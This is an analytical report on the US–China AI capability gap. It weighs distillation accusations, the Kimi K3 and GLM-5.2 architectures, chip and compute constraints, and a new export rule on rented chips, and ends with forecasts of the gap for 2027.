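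Sixteen million conversations would hardly matter for the first stage of training. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they contain 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Z.ai used for GLM-5. But fine-tuning takes far less data. DeepSeek's experiment with the Qwen model used about 800,000 examples, about a quarter of Moonshot's alleged share of the conversations. DeepSeek's own alleged share is only 150,000, and it would be hard to explain V4 Pro with so few.

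The amount each lab allegedly took from Anthropic's models also doesn't match its results. MiniMax is accused of taking the most, but in April it was further behind the US frontier than Moonshot was. It hardly improved over the next four months, as we would expect if Anthropic had cut off a lab that was taking a lot from its models. But MiniMax's M4 model had caught up with Moonshot's best by December, so MiniMax may only have been between releases during those four months.

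The US government also made accusations. In an April memo that ASIS International quotes, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In July, he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, industrial-scale distillation.

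China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Chinese officials had been less categorical at private talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

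The Reuters investigation, based on more than 300 Chinese documents, leaves little doubt that distillation is widespread. Reuters' sources disagree about how much it explains Chinese models' narrowing of the gap. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

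The official's claim conflicts with the ECI gap, which was no smaller in September 2026 than a year earlier. That still leaves the question of how Chinese labs kept pace with far less computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) credits their talent, loopholes in chip controls, and distillation, and adds that distilling effectively also requires a minimum amount of computing power. This explanation is more plausible than distillation alone, though Anthropic wants the government to act on both the loopholes and distillation, which may influence its account.

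### Kimi K3

K3's architecture is the best evidence that Moonshot does original research. Three-quarters of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of looking back at each one. Moonshot described this method in *Kimi Linear* in October 2025, seven months before Fable 5 came out. The paper presents it as an extension of an existing method, Gated DeltaNet. K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which let a layer retrieve information directly from much earlier layers.

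The description is precise enough to check. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on the technical report, explains one improvement over the earlier version. The method has to divide by a number that shrinks with every token, and the result could become too large for the chip's fast number format. Moonshot limited the shrinkage to a factor of e⁵ per token, so over a block of 16 tokens the result can't exceed e⁸⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁴, which fits. The whole calculation can then run on the fastest part of the chip.

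Other researchers have started to build on this work. *Complex KDA* (2026), by a group with German, Swiss and EU funding, extends Kimi Delta Attention. According to hfviewer, 29 percent of new models use linear attention, the broader family it belongs to, up from almost none a year earlier. Moonshot can't take credit for all of that, because Alibaba and MiniMax have also used hybrid designs. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic has adopted any of these methods.

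Moonshot also borrowed a lot for K3, but mostly from DeepSeek. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's latent attention to DeepSeek's V2 and its way of sharing work among experts to V3. Moonshot replaced V3's fixed adjustments with a direct calculation from the distribution of the router's scores. It also trained K3's image encoder from scratch instead of starting from an existing model such as Google's SigLIP.

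First place in front-end coding is a modest sign of originality, since US models could already do the task nearly as well.

Moonshot's own figures are enough to explain K3's score without distillation. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists ECI scores for open-weight models, including 157.4 for K3 and 146.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. If growth in spending on computing power accounted for all of the US labs' progress, this 11.4-point gain would take 2.5 to 3.1 times as much effective compute. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters, compared with 32 billion for K2. Multiplying that increase by the 2.5-fold efficiency gain gives K3 about eight times K2's effective compute per training token. If compute mattered only half as much as assumed, the same gain would take six to 9.5 times as much, so eight times would still be about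 enough.

This rough calculation relies on an efficiency figure that outsiders haven't reproduced. It shows that K3 could have reached its score without borrowing, but it doesn't settle the accusation that Moonshot borrowed.

The timing limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5, which came out 37 days before K3 and which Anthropic had to withdraw for part of that time. Moonshot must have chosen K3's architecture and done most of the training before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5's answers could have helped only in the last stages of training, although Moonshot may have used older Claude models for longer. The footnotes to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), show that Moonshot had access to Fable 5 and ran it on some tests, but any lab needs such access to compare its model with a rival's.

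The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's strengths and weaknesses are what you would expect from a model trained on Claude's answers. K3 is good at general coding but weak at writing exploits, and Anthropic's safety filters block answers about exploits.

However, K3 is just as weak on very hard mathematics, which the filters don't block. On both ExploitBench and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it scored a little over 40 percent of the best US models' results. Unlike the filters, a general weakness at the hardest tasks explains both scores. Five months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so Moonshot evidently found a way to teach those skills.

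K3 is therefore most likely a largely original model, with some help from US models in fine-tuning, though how much is unclear. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models in-house and distilled them into K3, but an in-house teacher could have started from examples that Claude wrote.

### GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2's architecture is less original, and Z.ai is more open about its use of US models. Z.ai took latent attention, GRPO and DeepSeek Sparse Attention from DeepSeek. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts by selecting the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and ignoring the rest.

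Z.ai had to solve some problems itself to make these methods work. With its training algorithm, latent attention did worse than the older design, scoring 33.5 instead of 38.5 on a coding test. Training each attention head separately raised the score to 36.7 and made up for the loss on several other tests. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes a later addition in GLM-5.2, which chooses the relevant tokens once for every four layers instead of in each one. This cuts the computation per token 2.9-fold for texts of a million tokens. These are useful engineering advances, but they mainly make the model cheaper to run on long texts, so they probably explain little of its score on short tests.

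The section on reinforcement learning describes how Z.ai used US models. Z.ai kept mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. This avoids wasting computing power on problems that are too easy, impossible or flawed. The US models helped Z.ai choose the problems, but GLM-5 still had to find its own solutions rather than learn the reasoning from those models.

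A slowdown would limit this kind of borrowing. If the best US models stopped improving, Z.ai could no longer use them to pick out problems that those models can't solve. It would need another way to check the answers to harder problems, such as paying experts, which it already does for some questions.

Z.ai's report also gives some evidence against wholesale copying. The company says it filtered AI-generated text out of the mathematics and science part of the initial training data. GLM-5.2 was far behind the US models on PortBench, the held-out software test, so whatever it borrowed didn't give it their general programming skill.

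### Papers, staff and proof that it can be done

Followers learn much of what they know from published work. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens to adapt its V3.2 model to sparse attention. Z.ai, which could read how DeepSeek had done it, needed 20 billion, about 2 percent as many.

The training algorithm behind GLM-5 shows how an idea can pass back and forth between developers. The American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon in 2024. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025) presented a more stable version for very large models. Z.ai then applied Muon to each attention head separately in February 2026, and Moonshot did something very similar in K3 five months later. Moonshot may have had the idea independently, as labs working on the same problem often do.

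US companies take part in this exchange too. The Solar report names Nvidia, alongside DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as an earlier user of its method for combining several teachers into one student. Moonshot released six engineering packages with K3, including fast code for its attention method, under licences that let anyone use them. The US government seems to want this exchange to continue. In July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration defended open-weight models in the same week it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic.

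Researchers who change labs bring knowledge that papers leave out, especially about what didn't work. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's Seed team, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist. One experienced researcher can save a lab months of failed experiments, but outsiders can't measure how much such moves contribute.

Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it kept the method secret but showed that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Every other lab then knew that this direction was worth the money, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. scaling01 lists this among the reasons for fast Chinese progress, along with distillation, training aimed at well-known tests, and luck. Restricting access to models can't stop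 followers from learning what is possible, but they can only learn it this way while the leader keeps finding new things.

Chinese labs also learn from one another. *Reasoning is topologically simple* lists ECI scores in which the best models from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are within 2.3 points of each other. The other three labs' models came out within seven weeks of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reading each other's reports and downloading each other's models would bring labs close together, but so could similar limits on chips or learning from the same US models. If shared methods are the main reason, a US slowdown would leave that source of progress largely intact.

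## Forecasting the gap if the leaders slow

A forecast of the gap has to start with the cause of the leader's slowdown, because some causes would slow the followers too and others wouldn't. Once an analyst knows the size of the gap and each side's pace, forecasting the next year is simple arithmetic.

### What each cause does to a follower

| Cause of the slowdown | Follower's pace | Follower's access to the leaders' models |
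| --- | --- | --- |
| A technical limit | Normal until the follower reaches the same limit | Unchanged, but there is less and less to learn |
| A US shortage of power, chips or money | Normal, unless the follower runs short too | Unchanged, but new models come more slowly |
| Leaders hold back finished models | Slower if the follower borrows a lot | Limited to older models |
| A pause by choice or by law | Normal at first, then slower if the follower borrows a lot | Old models stay available, new ones stop |

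If a training method stopped giving results, Chinese labs would gain on US labs for some months just by reaching the point where it stopped. After that, labs in both countries would be looking for a new method, which takes experiments that need chips. US labs have far more chips, so a shared technical problem probably wouldn't put China ahead for long.

A power shortage in the US would help China more. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US*, describe electricity as China's one advantage and think its vast building programme could help narrow the gap. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the US by the end of 2026 and just over 24 in China. This US lead of 2.3 to one is much smaller than its lead in chips, but a power shortage would still have to be severe before China could run more AI than the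 US.

A shortage of Nvidia chips would hurt Chinese labs as well as US ones, because both use them. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned US chips. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres.

If US labs ran short of money, they would rent fewer chips and rental prices would fall. A US rule from November 2026 makes it hard for Chinese labs to rent the spare chips. Chinese labs are also losing the price advantage that won them customers. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index and scores 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 and scores 57.

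Withholding releases shrinks only the public gap. Suppose the best public US model gains 7 points in a year, while the labs' internal models and the Chinese models each gain 14. A public gap of 7 points would close, but the best internal models would still be 7 points ahead. The public gap would reappear when the labs released them. A follower that relies on US outputs would have nothing new to train on, so the real gap might grow.

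scaling01, which blamed withheld releases for much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up, predicted that nobody would talk of a catch-up once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which it assumed were already finished. That was half right, because GPT-6 Astra clearly beat the old ECI record but Fable 5.1 hardly did.

A deliberate pause is the most disputed case. *America First*, by mtslive, notes that some people in the US debate fear China would overtake a slower US, yet also argue that Chinese labs progress by copying US models. If copying explains most of China's progress, the US could slow the whole world down without a treaty. mtslive calls this speculation, and Kimi K3's original architecture is a good reason to doubt the strong version of the claim about copying. mtslive also suggests measuring the share of each non-US release that depends on the public capabilities of US models.

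The effect of a law would also depend on what it banned. A ban on releases would let US labs keep improving their models in private. If the law instead banned large training runs, that progress would stop, but the labs' existing models would stay on sale, and a follower that learns from them could keep doing so for some months.

### What Chinese labs have to work with

How far a follower can go alone depends heavily on computing power, and China's own supply is small. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would match the computing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, while Nvidia's would match 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes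 of Epoch's error ranges.

Part of that output depends on Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to feed data to the processor quickly. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. By 2028, Nvidia will still have about 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can supply, and will get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia a 99-to-one advantage, so Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese memory. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

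Epoch has also estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) bases the estimate on the site's power capacity, worked out from cooling units visible in satellite images, and its likely chips, estimated from Huawei's sales figures. The result is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of 3 to 12 percent if Colossus 2's capacity is treated as exact. Cottier and Bye expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

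Yet 81,000 H100-equivalents would be plenty for a single training run. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as Z.ai used for GLM-5, and Horinger ran as efficiently as the Nvidia chips that trained DeepSeek's V3, the whole site could have finished K3's first stage of training in about eight days. At a quarter of that efficiency, it would have taken about a month. The shortage hurts Chinese labs mostly by limiting the chips they have for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

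DeepSeek is trying to rely more on Huawei. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the site would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents, matching Horinger's present capacity. Based on estimates that Huxiu reports, DeepSeek will have at most 125,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The new site would add about two-thirds to that if the estimate doesn't already include it. But 160,000 chips is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait for them.

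Other Chinese companies have made bigger claims for domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether Meituan could really have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them.

Hart reports that the Chinese government is targeting 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of investment over five years. If the target refers to ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone.

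### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese labs have made up for part of the shortage by using Nvidia chips abroad. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's restricted GB300 servers in Thailand, probably to train its models.

On November 19, 2026, the US closed much of this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in other countries.

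Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 rates about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Training Kimi K3 on that many would take more than two years under the same assumptions as before. Splitting the work between linked data centres doesn't avoid the threshold, because the rule adds their capacity together.

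The rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) notes that Asian data centres have started looking for US customers to replace Chinese ones. The rule could therefore ease a chip shortage at the leaders as well as worsen one in China.

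The Business Times also has the best evidence of how this might affect Chinese progress. People familiar with Moonshot said the company expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release still brought the same gain, a 12-month interval would halve Moonshot's pace to about 7 ECI points a year. The pace may fall by less, since a lab with more time can put more into each model. But longer intervals also add to the measured lag, because a lab's best model is on average three months old if it releases every six months and six months old if it releases once a year.

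Z.ai has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person told The Business Times that the delay was partly because of US labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, points out that Washington and the US labs moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, the slowdown alone won't show which of these restrictions caused it. The dates help a little, because safeguards against distillation were already delaying Z.ai in November, while overseas data centres have until February to get licences. Weak Chinese releases this winter would therefore point more to the loss of distillation than to the loss of chips.

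US policy could also change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so these chips would supply 3.4 times as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. A pause at US labs would make such exports more tempting, because Nvidia would have fewer customers at home. However, Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid US chips even when they could get a licence.

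### Leaders that use AI for their research

The leaders may speed up even while some of these causes hold them back, because AI now does a lot of their research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's model-development tasks led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, AI agents did half a working day of work per researcher each day in May and 5.7 working days in October.

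These figures exaggerate the effect on progress. In the four weeks to October 18, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran only 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025, although the agents' work had grown elevenfold since May. More experiments don't lead to proportionally better models, either.

METR's estimate for all developers, a speed-up of 1.4 times, is a more reasonable basis for a forecast. At that rate, the leaders' pace would rise from 14 points a year to about 20. If the leaders then chose to slow by 29 percent, they would be back at 14, and a follower that had kept its old pace would not gain on them.

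How much this force widens the gap depends on whether followers can use it too. Suppose a follower 7 points behind gets the same speed-up six months later, once its models are as good as the leader's were when the leader sped up. The gap grows to 9.8 points in those six months and then stops growing, and the time lag remains six months. If the follower never gets the speed-up, the gap keeps growing by 5.6 points a year.

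Anthropic expects something closer to the second outcome. It argues that labs with more computing power can find better algorithms by running more experiments, and that AI researchers will strengthen this advantage. But Anthropic also accuses Chinese labs of using US models to speed up their own research, which would give followers some of the benefit. They could continue during a pause in US releases, although the US models they use would stop improving.

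Withholding releases interferes with automated research less than the other causes of a slowdown do, because the labs can still use their best models themselves. A power or chip shortage would limit automated research, since AI agents and their experiments compete for the same hardware. A law could ban automated research or leave it alone, and that choice might affect the gap more than any limit on releases.

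### A forecast for 2027

If the Chinese frontier had kept gaining 14 points a year since Kimi K3, it would be about 7 points below the adjusted US record of 170 in early December. The table shows how that 7-point gap would change after a year at different paces of progress. Negative numbers mean China is ahead, and each pace already includes any effect of borrowing.

| US pace (points a year) | China gains 14 | China gains 10.5 | China gains 7 |
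| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 14 | 7 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 0 | −7 | −3.5 | 0 |

For China, the middle column, a gain of 10.5 points a year, seems the most realistic. A gain of 14 would mean the new restrictions had no effect, and a gain of 7 would mean every Chinese lab did as badly as Moonshot fears. If China gains 10.5 points, the gap shrinks only if the US gains less than that, and China catches up within the year only if the US gains 3.5 or less.

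A modest US slowdown in 2027 probably wouldn't let China catch up, but a complete halt lasting a year probably would. The forecast depends more on China's pace than on the starting gap, which could easily be 2 or 3 points larger or smaller.

### Published forecasts and their record

| Forecast | Main assumption | Evidence by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, May 2025: China will likely match US models in 2025 | Chinese models keep closing the gap on benchmarks | Wrong on the ECI |
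| Anthropic, May 2026: the US could lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028 | The US tightens chip controls and limits distillation | Too early to judge |
| scaling01, July 2026: Chinese models won't catch up on the ECI | Both countries' trends continue | Right so far |
| scaling01, July 2026: China passes the US on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 | S-shaped trends continue | Now looks unlikely |
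| scaling01, July 2026: China reaches Mythos Preview's ECI score in March 2027 | The Chinese trend continues | May happen early |

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) was wrong about the models, since the US still led by 6.9 ECI points in late January 2026. Its argument that the lasting US advantage was in computing power has held up well.

Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months would require China to slow down a lot. If the US keeps gaining 14 points a year and China starts six months behind, China's pace would have to fall to 10.5 points a year for the lag to reach 12 months after two years, and to 3.5 points for it to reach 24 months. If China gained 10.5 points a year but the US slowed to 7, the US lead would be gone after two years.

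Anthropic's commercial and policy interests may influence this forecast too. The forecast is hard to prove wrong, because if the lead stays small, Anthropic can say that the controls were too weak. The November rule has made its alternative scenario, in which Washington does nothing, out of date.

scaling01's two crossing forecasts disagree because Chinese labs had been gaining faster than US labs on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, but not on the ECI. (One passage puts the crossing on the Artificial Analysis index in early 2027 rather than late 2027.) scaling01 checked whether the index's upper limit caused this by converting the scores to an unlimited scale, and Moonshot and Z.ai still came out faster at their peak. That fits its suspicion that Chinese labs train for well-known tests.

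The new version of the index, which relies more on non-public tests, supports that explanation. For the forecast to come true, China would have to close an 18-point gap in about a year, but the gap has been growing since late October.

The forecast for Mythos Preview gives a forward lag of 11 months from the model's announcement in April 2026. scaling01's trends for single labs have followers reaching that level sooner, Moonshot on December 23, 2026 and Z.ai on December 31. Adding 14 points a year to Kimi K3's own score gives an even earlier date, November 27, for matching Fable 5, which is about as strong as Mythos Preview.

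Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that the earlier forecast dates may be closer to correct. Its October score on the old Artificial Analysis index probably put it above Fable 5, and it matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. By those two measures, China needed about six months to match Mythos Preview. But the forecast was about the ECI, and neither result can substitute for an ECI score. The newer GLM-5.4 and MiniMax-M4 add little evidence, since neither clearly beats K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. Even if China reached Mythos Preview's ECI score early, it would still be well behind Fable 5.2.

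### What to watch for

The thresholds below are based on a normal pace of 14 ECI points a year, with all scores from one version of the index. A single release can cross a threshold by chance, so it makes sense to look for at least two signs that agree.

| Date | Observation | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 30, 2027 | No US model has beaten Fable 5.2, and there is no sign that the labs are holding back finished models | Leader slowdown, as an early warning |
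| November 9, 2027 | The US has gained less than 7 points since Fable 5.2 and has also slowed on another test with room to rise | Leader slowdown |
| March 31, 2027 | GLM-5.5 is out and scores at least 60 percent on PortBench, although safeguards against distillation still work | Local advance |
| August 17, 2027 | China has gained at least 7 points in the six months since the licence deadline, with little access to US models or rented chips | Local advance |
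| July 16, 2027 | Moonshot has released no successor to the K3 series, although it kept its overseas chips | Earlier gains were partly borrowed |
| Four to eight months after a US slowdown begins | China's pace falls by at least a third, although its labs have as many chips as before and no shared technical limit is in sight | Earlier gains were largely borrowed |
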